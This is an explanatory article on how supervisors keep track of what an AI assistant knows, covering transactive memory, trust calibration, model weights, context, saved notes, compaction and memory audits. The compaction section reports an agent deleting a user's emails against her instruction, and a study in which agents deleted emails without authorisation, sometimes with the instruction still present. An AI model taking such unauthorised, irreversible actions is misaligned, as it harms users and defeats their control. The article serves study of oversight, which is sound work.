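# How human supervisors keep track of what an AI system knows

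## What does it mean for a supervisor to know what an AI knows?

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring it and being able to question, correct, override or stop it. Part of that job is judging what the system knows. A supervisor will not supply information that they believe the system already has, and will probably not check points on which they believe it is dependable. Well before anyone supervised a chatbot, psychologists met the same problem among human colleagues, and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) met it in cockpits and control rooms. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from these two fields.

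Take an analyst who supervises an AI assistant in a purchasing department. The assistant drafts one-page summaries of supplier contracts and she signs them off. Last week a draft gave New York law as the governing law of a contract, because the main agreement chose it. A later amendment had switched the contract to English law. The analyst told the assistant to read the amendments before filling in that line. Today a new contract comes in, also with amendments, and the draft puts England as the governing law. Before she signs, she has to judge whether the assistant knows the governing law, whether it has kept last week's correction, and whether the correction will come up now, while it matters. All she has to go on is the draft. That makes four separate questions:

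1. What does the system know? "Know" means here only that the system has information from which it can dependably produce the right answer. It implies nothing about belief or understanding. Even so, the word covers two different matters in this case: which law the parties chose, a fact on paper, and what English law does with a cap on damages, which the assistant can have only from training or from reference text.
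2. What has it stored? The software may have saved last week's correction as a lasting note, or the correction may have disappeared when the conversation closed.
3. What can it retrieve? A saved note has no effect on today's summary unless the software puts it in front of the model during drafting.
4. What does it show? The analyst sees one line of text, and the line looks the same whether the assistant read the amendments or guessed.

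The answers can differ because an AI system keeps information in several places, including the model's trained weights, the text the model is currently working with, and files outside the model. The draft could be right even though the correction is gone, if the main agreement also happened to choose English law. A wrong draft could have any of several causes, each with its own remedy. If the assistant never had the amendment, the analyst must upload it. If the note was lost, she must save it again. If the note exists but was not retrieved, saving it again will not help.

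### Transactive memory and the directory

In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues used the term transactive memory to describe how close partners divide up what they remember. For example, one partner keeps track of the bills and the other of the birthdays, and each asks the other when needed. In *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991) compared this to computers with physically separate memories, which can share their contents if each keeps a directory, a short, up-to-date record of what the others hold. Members of a group similarly learn in outline what the others know in detail. In this sense, a directory is one member's beliefs about what each other member, human or AI, knows and can supply. A transactive memory system is the knowledge divided among the group's members, together with their directories.

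The system goes through the same stages as an individual's memory. At encoding, the group settles, by agreement or habit, who will hold new information. During storage, that person keeps the detail and everyone else remembers only who has it. At retrieval, whoever needs the detail checks this directory of who knows what and asks. *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1995) divides the upkeep into updating the directory, allocating information to members, and using the directory to coordinate retrieval. The analyst has done much of this without thinking about it. Last week she allocated the amendment rule to the assistant and updated her directory to match. This morning she depends on the assistant to retrieve the rule, and she cannot watch it do so.

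Wegner and colleagues describe several ways that entries get into a directory, and each has a counterpart in the analyst's case. People start from stereotypes about age or sex when they meet a stranger, much as the analyst starts from general notions of what computers are good at. Partners also negotiate, so that whoever agrees to do the bills becomes the source on money. When the assistant replies that it will check amendments in future, this looks like such an agreement, though the reply may read the same whether or not the software saved anything. People also judge by perceived expertise. They infer that a partner who likes the zoo knows about animals, and the analyst may infer that an assistant that writes a good paragraph on indemnities knows contract law. Finally, people credit whoever heard the news first, longest or most recently, and the analyst may credit the assistant because it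 has just received the entire contract file.

Between people these inferences work tolerably well. Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 dating couples, kept some together and paired others with a stranger of the opposite sex, and had each pair study 64 items from seven fields such as food, history and television. The real couples who answered a questionnaire agreed about which partner was more expert in an average of 5.52 of the seven fields, against 4.04 for strangers and 3.5 by chance. Without instructions on how to divide the work, real couples recalled 31.40 items between them, more than the strangers did, although Wegner and colleagues call this difference not particularly robust. When the experimenters told each partner which fields to remember, real couples recalled only 23.75 items and did worse than strangers given the same instruction. The paper prints two slightly different sets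 of averages for the strangers, but the direction is the same in both. Wegner and colleagues think the imposed plan interfered with an arrangement the couples already had. The groups were small and the exact mechanism is guesswork, but the finding does suggest that people can disrupt a working directory of who knows what by reorganising it from outside.

People can also agree about who knows what and be wrong. A whole department can believe that the assistant reads amendments when it does not. *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* therefore separates accuracy, how correct members' perceptions of each other's expertise are, from sharedness, how similar those perceptions are.

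Researchers usually cannot look at a directory directly, so they look for signs of one. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, built a 15-item questionnaire and tried it on 124 laboratory teams, 64 student consulting teams and 27 teams from technology companies. It covers three signs:

- specialization: members hold different knowledge;
- credibility: members rely on what the others know;
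- coordination: the group brings its knowledge together smoothly.

Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, later complained that many researchers had mistaken these signs for the parts of the system, which are the organised store of knowledge and the processes of encoding, storing and retrieving it. The signs count as evidence only when all three appear together, since a group may coordinate well just because it has a strict schedule or a clear hierarchy. Similarly, the analyst's work with the assistant may run smoothly because the summary template coordinates it. Smooth work would then be no evidence that the assistant holds the amendment rule.

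Lewis and Herndon also object to the popular definition of transactive memory as a shared understanding of who knows what, partly because it leaves out the processes. A group can have a correct directory of where knowledge is stored and still fail to retrieve that knowledge. In the analyst's case, that is a problem with the third question but not the second.

### Mental models, situation awareness and trust

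A directory covers who knows what. Supervisors also need some idea of how the system will behave. The human-factors literature has its own terms for this, which writers often conflate.

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* emphasises how a mental model is organised. It consists of concepts and the associations among them, so two people may know the same facts but connect them differently. The analyst's model might include the idea that the assistant handles short files better than long ones. Unlike her directory, which she uses to locate knowledge, this model helps her predict the assistant's behaviour.

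A shared mental model exists when teammates' models of the task and of each other agree closely enough for them to anticipate one another. Unlike a plain mental model, it is a relation between several people's models. It depends on knowledge that members have in common, whereas transactive memory also requires them to know different things. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse gave the classic statement of the idea in 1993. As Lim and Klein (2006) summarise it, a team is most likely to be effective if its members share four models, including one of the equipment and one of the task. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, add that members need common knowledge of goals, individual tasks and roles, and their teammates.

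To show how much knowledge teammates need to share, Stout and colleagues use the example of a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably does not need to understand the radar in detail, but should understand when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope, so as to supply it. Someone supervising an AI is in much the same position. The analyst does not need to know how a language model works internally, but she must be able to tell when it does not have the amendment. The evidence that such knowledge helps is old and mostly indirect. Stout and colleagues cite a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in which the men who scored better on a test of their crewmates' duties belonged to crews rated as more effective. That is a correlation, and good crews may simply learn more about each other.

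The need also varies with the work. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) contrast medical and military teams, whose members must anticipate each other under time pressure, with knowledge teams such as software designers and consultants. The analyst belongs in the second group. She has time to ask questions, which a surgeon often does not, but she will ask only if she has some sign that she needs to.

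Situation awareness, as the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defines it, means perceiving what is happening now, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, point out that these levels do not run strictly in order, since a person's understanding also directs what she looks at. Situation awareness differs from a mental model, which is an understanding of how a system works in general. Stout and colleagues give the example of Eastern Airlines Flight 401. In December 1972 its crew, absorbed by a faulty landing-gear light, failed to recognise that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft crashed into the Florida Everglades. The pilots presumably understood how an autopilot works, but they did not know that this one was off. The analyst can likewise understand quite well how saved notes work and still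 not know that today's draft was written without one.

Calibrated trust is trust in an AI output that rises and falls with the chance that the output is correct. This definition follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in automated equipment of all kinds, which asked that an operator's trust match what the equipment can do. Calibrated trust is an attitude, a readiness to rely, while the other terms describe how a person pictures the world. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance where complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical. Nearly everyone who uses a language model is in that position, including the analyst, who trusts the governing-law line partly because she cannot trace it.

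### Where a wrong directory does harm

Oversight in practice has three steps: the supervisor notices that something may be wrong, judges whether it is, and intervenes. A wrong directory entry can do damage at each step, but it does the most damage at the first.

Suppose the analyst wrongly believes that the assistant has the amendment rule. She has no reason to open the amendments, so she doesn't see the error or correct it. If she does notice something odd, she is more likely to trust the draft because she thinks it rests on a check that never took place. And if she decides to step in, she may choose the wrong remedy, such as repeating the rule in a conversation that the software will again discard. Wegner and colleagues describe a further problem in couples, where each partner fails to store an item because they expect the other to remember it. Similarly, an analyst who thinks the assistant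 has the rule may leave it out of the department's checklist, so that neither the assistant nor the checklist contains it.

An entry can also be wrong in the other direction. If the assistant applies the rule but the analyst thinks it does not, she rereads every amendment herself. The summaries will be correct, but she spends hours on a line that was safe and has less attention for the others. Lee and See call the two failures misuse, where people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, where they reject capabilities it has. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) makes the same distinction for automated driving: too much trust endangers the driver and other road users, and too little means losing the benefit. In contract work, misuse is more dangerous because it is harder to notice than disuse, which shows up as overtime.

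Feedback should correct bad entries over time, but faster for some kinds of task than for others. Lewis and Herndon propose, as a hypothesis to be tested, that groups learn who knows what more readily when an answer is demonstrably right or wrong. That seems plausible here. Anyone who opens the amendment can see which law governs. Nothing comparable settles whether a summary stressed the right commercial risks, so a mistaken belief about the assistant's skill at that could last for years.

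### Why an AI is an unusual teammate

All of these ideas were developed for people, or for machines with a fixed and limited function. Gao and colleagues argue that strategies that work in human teams should not simply be applied to AI, and they mention an AI system's adaptability, its programmed nature and its lack of social interaction. Their argument is theoretical, but three features of current assistants support it. Each undermines a cue that people use to fill in a directory.

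An assistant's competence is uneven. A colleague who can explain a difficult point about indemnities can almost certainly count the days in a notice period, so the analyst can safely infer one skill from the other. That inference is much weaker for a language model, which can do well on the hard task and fail the easy one, since its abilities need not follow human ideas of difficulty. The analyst's directory therefore needs more specific entries than "good at contracts", and she has to establish them case by case.

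Fluent wording, too, is a poor sign of knowledge. People who are unsure of a fact often hesitate or qualify it, and listeners learn to notice this. A language model learns from text to produce likely continuations, so its prose is well formed whether or not the fact is right. It can sound just as confident describing the wrong law as it does describing English law. The analyst can sensibly rely on tone with a junior colleague, but tone is a much weaker cue with a model.

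Finally, an assistant can change overnight. The supplier may replace the underlying model, or alter how the product saves notes, without changing the name or the screen. Human groups adapt badly even when a change is much easier to see. Lewis and Herndon describe a 2007 laboratory experiment in which groups learned an assembly task, developed a transactive memory system, and then had one member replaced. They tended to keep using the old division of knowledge, and their performance suffered. When the experimenters coached such groups to pause and reflect on what the group knew, the problem went away, and those groups did better than groups that had kept all their members. But the groups could see that someone new had joined. The analyst may have no sign that her assistant has changed, in which case she will keep relying on her directory of what the old one knew.

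## Where does an AI system keep what it knows?

The analyst's assistant consists of a language model and the software that the supplier has built around it, and either can hold information. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory in such a product. Parametric memory is what training has stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Contextual memory is the text that the model receives for its current response. External memory consists of logs, user profiles, documents and databases outside the model. The software copies selected passages from these into the context. The paper is a conceptual essay with no experiments, but its three kinds of memory match separate parts of current products, and other researchers have measured how each fails.

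In the purchasing case, the model's knowledge of how English law treats a cap on damages can come from its weights. An uploaded amendment reaches the model through the context, and last week's correction can survive only in external memory. Users often confuse these layers. Lin suggests that they ask where a product stores information, how long it keeps it and how it reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers them.

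### The weights

Information gets into the weights through training. In the first and longest phase, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model more accurately predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Later training on example answers and human preferences changes the same weights. Lin describes the result as a lossy, biased compression of the training data.

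Training then stops, and ordinary use does not change the weights, so the analyst's correction last week did not alter them. The supplier may use logged conversations to train a later model, but she cannot count on that model retaining a single remark. Parametric knowledge lasts as long as the supplier keeps the same version of the model in service, but it goes out of date. If Parliament changes the law on damages after training ends, the weights still reflect the old law.

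An AI model computes a probability for each possible next token from the context, so a fact stored in its weights appears only if the context makes the right words likely. Nobody can look the fact up in the weights as they would in a list. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's recall depends on context, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it either finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the answers to either task were right. They then removed the passage and asked four questions, two in the original direction and two reversed. They counted the fact as known only if the model passed the same threshold on all four.

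The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. Recall depended partly on the direction of the question. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. This gap disappeared with multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the models had stored the link but had trouble recalling it from one direction. The rarity of a fact had a larger effect. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, close to the 99.5% for popular ones, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Rewording a question made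 no significant difference. Reasoning before answering helped, and models built to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but not recalled directly.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. Wikipedia is also an easier test than contract law, because developers almost certainly train on it. Even so, the results show that a wrong answer does not always mean the fact is missing. If the assistant cannot name the section of a statute that limits liability caps, it may still explain that section correctly when the analyst gives its number. Likewise, a right answer to a direct question does not guarantee that the assistant will recall the fact while drafting a summary. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for knowledge that it does not state, but a customer can only ask it questions.

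### The context

For each response, the software assembles a context from the supplier's instructions, the conversation so far, uploaded files, the output of tools such as a web search, and any notes it has retrieved. The model receives the context as one sequence of tokens, up to a fixed limit. Information stays in the context only while the software keeps including it. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (Ai, 2026) therefore treats the context as the place where a system uses its memory and reserves the word "memory" for what lies outside the context.

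The model processes everything in its context, so it needs no separate search to call up something there, but it processes the context unevenly. Ai cites evidence that accuracy tends to be highest when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of the input, and lowest when it is in the middle. Accuracy also falls as inputs grow. *Slipstream* (2026) collects reports of drops ranging from 13.9% to 85%, even though all the relevant information was still present. An amendment halfway through a long contract file can therefore be in the context and still have no effect on the draft.

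The chat on the analyst's screen can differ from what the model received. It usually leaves out the supplier's instructions and any notes that the software inserted, and it can include material that the model no longer receives. *Context editing*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes a setting that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model. If the assistant opened the amendment with a file-reading tool an hour ago, the screen may still show that it opened the file after the amendment's text has been cleared from the context.

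### External memory

External memory is the only one of the three that can carry last week's correction into today's work without a new model or a reminder from the analyst. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. The software picks out something to keep. Often it has a language model read the conversation and extract what seems worth saving.
2. The model shortens this to a sentence or two.
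3. The software compares the new note with existing ones, decides whether to add it, overwrite an old note or do nothing, and indexes the result. For the index it computes an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. When a request arrives, the software computes an embedding for the request as well and ranks the notes by similarity to it.
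5. It inserts the top few notes into the context, and the model writes its answer.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. For a request *q* and a note *m*, it is (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖), which equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts have little in common. The number of notes to insert, *k*, is a setting.

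Suppose the analyst's assistant holds five notes, *k* is 2, and the analyst types, "Summarise this supplier contract and give its governing law." The scores below are invented, but the procedure is standard.

| Rank | Stored note | Similarity | Inserted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the governing law in the first line of every contract summary. | 0.81 | Yes |
| 2 | English law governs last week's supplier contract. | 0.74 | Yes |
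| 3 | Read the amendments before filling in that line. | 0.52 | No |
| 4 | Write dates as day, month, year. | 0.33 | No |
| 5 | The legal team does not work on Fridays. | 0.18 | No |

The relevant note ranks third because it uses the analyst's wording from last week, "that line", which has little in common with a request about governing law. The model drafts the summary without the note, takes English law from the main agreement and ignores the amendments. If the analyst opens the list of saved notes to find out what went wrong, she will see her rule there and may conclude that the assistant applied it. Saving the rule again would only add a second note with the same low score. Rewriting it as "Before giving a contract's governing law, check whether an amendment changed it" would work better, because that wording has more in common with the requests the rule applies to.

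Failures of this sort seem to be common. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, asked 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, using three ways of writing notes and three ways of finding them. Depending on the combination, the system failed to retrieve enough information for 11–46% of the questions. It retrieved something relevant and still answered wrongly for only 4–8%. Average accuracy was 57.1% with keyword matching, 73.4% with cosine similarity alone, and 77.2% when a second model re-ranked the candidates. The study covers one model and one set of conversations. Its count of retrieval failures also includes cases where the notes never held enough detail, so it probably overstates how often a good note goes unread.

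Loss of detail is a separate problem that occurs earlier, at the second step. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "deathly allergic to peanuts", which a system might shorten to "allergic to peanuts". In one of the paper's tests, a character called Thorne built clockwork figures only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the figures and his motivation but not the threshold, and the model gave a vague answer about a day when his motivation was at 5. Retrieving more notes does little to fix such errors, because none of the notes contain the missing detail.

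An AI system can keep the full conversation instead of a summary. Yuan and colleagues found that raw text did as well as or better than summaries with two of their three search methods. Garg and colleagues, who built their tests to provoke failures, found that keeping the full text removed summarising errors but made it harder to gather facts scattered across several conversations. A supplier therefore has to choose between records that are faithful to the conversation and records that are easy to search, and the customer may never learn which it chose.

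The third step can go wrong too. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows a very small model overwriting a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. A larger model from the same family kept the fact. Such an error isn't visible on the surface, because the new note is well formed and any answer based on it is fluent.

### When a task outgrows the context

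An assistant that works through forty contracts in one session will eventually fill its context. The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction* describes as follows. When the input passes a set number of tokens, the software summarizes the conversation, and the model continues from the summary instead of the original text.

In 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. According to Yue, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the size of her inbox triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542*, also relies on her account of the cause.

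Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation under controlled conditions in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, when a message told it to continue but did not authorise deletion, it deleted emails in 30. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30 sessions, and in 75 of the 100 overall. A supervisor who judged only by results would have missed the 47 sessions where the instruction was lost but the agent deleted nothing. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes disobeyed the instruction even when it was in the context.

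Across a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of 269 instructions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and planted their instructions in long texts, many of them stitched together from unrelated conversations, which may explain much of the difference. The losses in the coding sessions were uneven in a way that matters for supervision. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone and 35.9% of those about how to work, a category that would include "Read the amendments first."

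Repeated compaction makes this worse. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the software instructed the model to preserve constraints. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule missing from one summary is missing from later ones too. Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a model writing plans into its summary and later being unable to distinguish them from established facts.

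The original words usually still exist. The analyst can scroll up and find her instruction, and the supplier's log may hold the whole session. But the model can't use the text unless something brings it back into the context. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but scores were no better than with the ordinary summary. The scores measured success at the task, which is a poor test of whether an agent would go back for a lost rule. Wang and colleagues had more success. Their software attached a separate list of the user's constraints to every summary, which kept over 90% of the constraints.

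Someone also has to notice that a detail is missing. *MemDoctor* (2026), which describes a tool for repairing memory errors, deliberately removed a figure from a stored note about warehouses, leaving only the statement that lead times fell "by a significant amount". The system repeated this phrase in its answer. The model reviewed its own work and found no error, because the answer matched the note. A separate check detected that the amount was missing from the note, and the tool recovered the figure from the original conversation.

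### Checking each place

Ai recommends testing three things separately: whether the system holds the right information, whether it retrieves and acts on that information, and whether the task succeeds. A supervisor cannot check the second by reading a list of saved notes. One way to test it is to run the same request several times with a given note and several times without it, then compare the drafts. Repeated runs are needed because a model's answers vary from run to run.

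| Place | How to check it | What a check cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn off search and documents, then ask for the fact several times, in both directions and as a multiple-choice question. | Whether a wrong answer means that the fact is absent, or whether a right one will come up during other work. |
| Context | Read the exact input that the software sent to the model, if the product makes it available. After compaction, compare the summary with the original conversation. | Whether the model used a passage that was there, or whether the next summary will keep it. |
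| External memory: saved notes | Open the notes, see which ones the software inserted, and run the request with and without the one that matters. | Whether the note will rank high enough for a differently worded request. |
| External memory: logs | Search for the original instruction or figure. | Whether any of it is in the context now. |

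## Do people know what an AI assistant has stored?

Checking each of these places takes time and some technical knowledge. Users who don't check have to rely on a mental model, their own idea of how the assistant's memory works. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about their mental models. Participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly students. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means inserting retrieved text into the context.) The interviews focused on ChatGPT, though participants also used other assistants.

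### What users believe

Zhang and colleagues found four mental models of an assistant's memory. A substantial group of participants thought of it as a buffer that empties at the end of each dialogue, which is roughly true of the context but leaves out saved notes. Others thought that the supplier added their conversations to the training data, so that whatever they typed became part of the model. They were confusing external memory with parametric knowledge, although a supplier may train a later model on logged conversations.

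Participants with some technical background often said the system summarises a conversation and picks out points to keep. This description comes closest to how saved notes usually work. Many others, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, admitted they did not know.

The sample is too small and young to show how common each belief is. The buffer belief may also have been correct for some products participants used. But the belief seems widespread. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health information in ChatGPT conversations, cites earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive information they disclosed would stay within one chat.

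These beliefs affected what people did. Some opened a new chat to "reset" an assistant that kept following a flawed instruction. One participant's assistant kept revising code to fit the first requirement it had received, and only starting again in a new environment fixed it. A new chat removes an instruction that is only in the context, but if the software has saved the instruction as a note, the new chat may load it again. Other participants left out or disguised private details. One had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

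If the analyst in the purchasing department held the buffer belief, she would retype her rule about amendments every morning, even if the software had saved it. She would also never think to look for an old note that was now wrong.

### What the memory page leaves out

Many assistants have a memory page, a settings screen that lists saved notes. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested how complete these pages are. They ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, using free accounts on five commercial assistants: ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

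The researchers invented two users with 83 personal attributes each, such as an employer, a medical condition or a favourite food. The users mentioned these details during ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, and never asked the assistant to remember them. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory, and looked for the details by reading the memory page, asking the assistant what it remembered in general, and asking about each attribute by name. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed.

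| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Question about each attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Jarin and colleagues found that the assistants' memory pages showed 20.7% of the attributes, while specific questions revealed 41.9%, about twice as many. They summarise this by saying that visible memory reveals "around 20%" less than the assistants store, which could be misread as meaning that a memory page shows four-fifths of what is there. The 20% refers to the gap of 21.2 percentage points. The results also differed widely between assistants. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing, while Claude's page and the specific questions each revealed 21 attributes.

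Even Claude's page was incomplete, and no single method found everything. The three methods together revealed 26 attributes for Claude, five more than the page listed. For ChatGPT they revealed 67, compared with 33 on the page and 59 from specific questions.

Users who ask only once will usually learn even less. The table counts an attribute if the researchers found any evidence of it, but on average only 21.3% of individual answers to the specific questions gave the right detail. A denial is also weak evidence that a detail isn't stored. In one example, Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it when the prompt was worded differently. Requests for help with a task sometimes revealed health details that direct questions had not.

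Jarin and colleagues cite *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which found that users had not initiated 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries. The analyst therefore cannot work out what her assistant has stored by recalling what she told it to save. She also cannot assume that last week's correction is gone just because the memory page does not list it. The audit covered personal details in consumer products, so it does not show how often work instructions go unlisted.

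### Telling stored information from guesses

An assistant can answer a question about a user correctly by guessing, even if it has stored nothing. If the invented user were called John and liked pizza, a model could guess both. Jarin and colleagues therefore chose details that were plausible but uncommon, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult. If an assistant names that illness in a new conversation, the information almost certainly came from the account. To check that the details were hard to guess, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how improbable they were, and compared the scores with those for common alternatives.

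This works less well for attributes with only a few possible values. A model will often be right about someone's marital status, gender or number of children by chance. Asking the same questions on new accounts that had never received the details would show how often guesses succeed, but Jarin and colleagues do not report doing this. The figures for rare illnesses are therefore more convincing than those for household size.

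The researchers had tens of thousands of answers to assess, so they used a language model, GPT-4.1, to compare each one with the true detail. Two people independently labelled a sample of 500 answers and settled their disagreements, and GPT-4.1 matched their final labels 99% of the time. That is accurate enough to establish a gap of 30 percentage points, but not to distinguish a disclosure rate of 0.5% from zero.

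Even with a more accurate judge, outside auditors would see only the assistant's answers. They could not tell whether a detail came from a hidden note, a profile built from several conversations or a leftover copy of a deleted chat. If the assistant does not give a detail, the supplier may still have it.

### What deletion removes

Next, the researchers deleted both the chat history and the saved memories, waited 48 hours to allow for delays that suppliers acknowledge, and asked again. Gemini's option to delete saved memories was unavailable, so the researchers followed Google's alternative instructions and deleted all activity. The figures below are shares of answers to specific questions, not of attributes, so they are not comparable with those in the previous table.

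| Assistant | Correct answers with saved memory kept | Correct answers after full deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |

Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five assistants still disclosed some details after deletion. The evidence is strong for ChatGPT and Replika, which gave details about health and relationships, but weak for Claude, whose 0.6% is within the judge's margin of error. Gemini disclosed nothing when asked directly, but gave correct details in 2.9% of its answers to other kinds of prompts. Copilot's result is hard to interpret because deletion made almost no difference in these accounts, yet only 1.9% of its answers were correct after deletion in accounts the researchers had built from different conversations. Such a difference is not surprising with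 two invented users per product.

One person whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed could delete a memory on screen but doubted that this removed it from the supplier's database. The audit partly supports that doubt but cannot settle it for any product, because only the supplier can inspect the database. The audit does show that an empty memory page is poor evidence that an assistant has forgotten something, so a supervisor who has deleted an outdated rule should still test whether it affects new work.

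### Which claims can a user check?

An assistant's own statements about its memory are another source of evidence. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) built a companion chatbot, Lita, which nine colleagues used for about a month. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, they compared Lita's statements about its memory with its internal logs. Outside auditors rarely have access to such logs.

Lita kept facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and a first-person account of how it was changing. The facts worked as intended, and all 253 remained in storage. The other two stores were meant to accumulate knowledge by raising an old note's confidence score when a new note matched it, instead of saving a duplicate. The software never did this because its matching test split each note at its spaces and required three words in common. The notes were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words,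 so the software treated each note as a single word and could not match any two.

All 586 notes in these two stores therefore kept their starting score of 0.3. When a store was full, the software was supposed to discard the note with the lowest score, but because all the scores were equal, it discarded the oldest. It kept 106 of 402 observations about users' habits. It kept 12 of 61 for the person who talked to Lita most, and 10 of 15 for the person who talked least.

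None of this was visible in conversation. Participants gave Lita's recall of past talks an average rating two-thirds of the way up the scale, which was reasonable because the software had kept the facts. They rated its understanding of their interests at the midpoint, although the software had thrown away nearly three-quarters of the relevant observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa themselves discovered the fault only about four months after preparing the questionnaire.

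They argue that what a user can check depends on where the evidence is:

- **In the system's behaviour.** Lita's self-description included a sensitivity to sound. Anyone could check this in the transcripts, where words about sound appeared in 18.2% of its unprompted messages and 3.5% of participants' messages.
- **In the user's own experience.** Users can judge whether they feel understood. Ikeda and Ishikawa also put Lita's claim that conversations had changed it in this group, and only one participant agreed with that claim. This classification seems generous, since a user may notice a change in behaviour without knowing what caused it.
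- **In the machinery.** Users notice when an assistant recalls or forgets a particular fact. They cannot see how many notes it discarded, or whether repeated corrections strengthened an existing note.

The analyst is in the same position. If the assistant says it puts the governing law in the first line, she can look at the first line. If it says it remembers her rule about amendments, she can test it on a contract where the rule changes the answer. But if it says it has learned the department's preferences over the past month, she cannot check how much it kept. A memory page would not help her check, because it shows only the current notes, not those that are gone. Lita's users could list its notes with a command, and the fault still went unnoticed.

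The study tested one faulty product on the developers' colleagues, and seven of the nine had sessions of under five minutes. The questionnaire was anonymous, so Ikeda and Ishikawa could not compare a person's ratings with the notes Lita held about that person. They present their explanation of the ratings as an interpretation, not a measured effect. But the fault itself is well documented. They recommend that suppliers report how many notes a system writes, merges and keeps, which customers could ask for without access to the code.

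### Does a visible, editable memory help?

Interview participants wanted more control over memory. They asked to approve notes before the software saved them, see which note it had replaced, and know which had influenced an answer. The last would be especially useful to a supervisor.

Some evidence suggests that people like to see an assistant's memory. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 pilot study by Yan, Fischer and Clos, in which adding memory to a chatbot lowered users' assessments of it when they could not see the memory and improved them when they could. But users can think well of a chatbot without knowing accurately what it has stored, and a page that lists only half of the stored details could make them overconfident.

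People also have to find the memory page. Xu and colleagues gave 15 regular users of AI a simulated assistant and a scenario in which they had told it something private that they did not want it to keep. Only three found the memory page unaided. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation. One participant asked it to forget a phone number, received confirmation, and then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant said it did not remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant did not believe the reply. The participant was right to be sceptical, since neither a promise to remember something nor a claim to have forgotten it proves what the assistant has stored.

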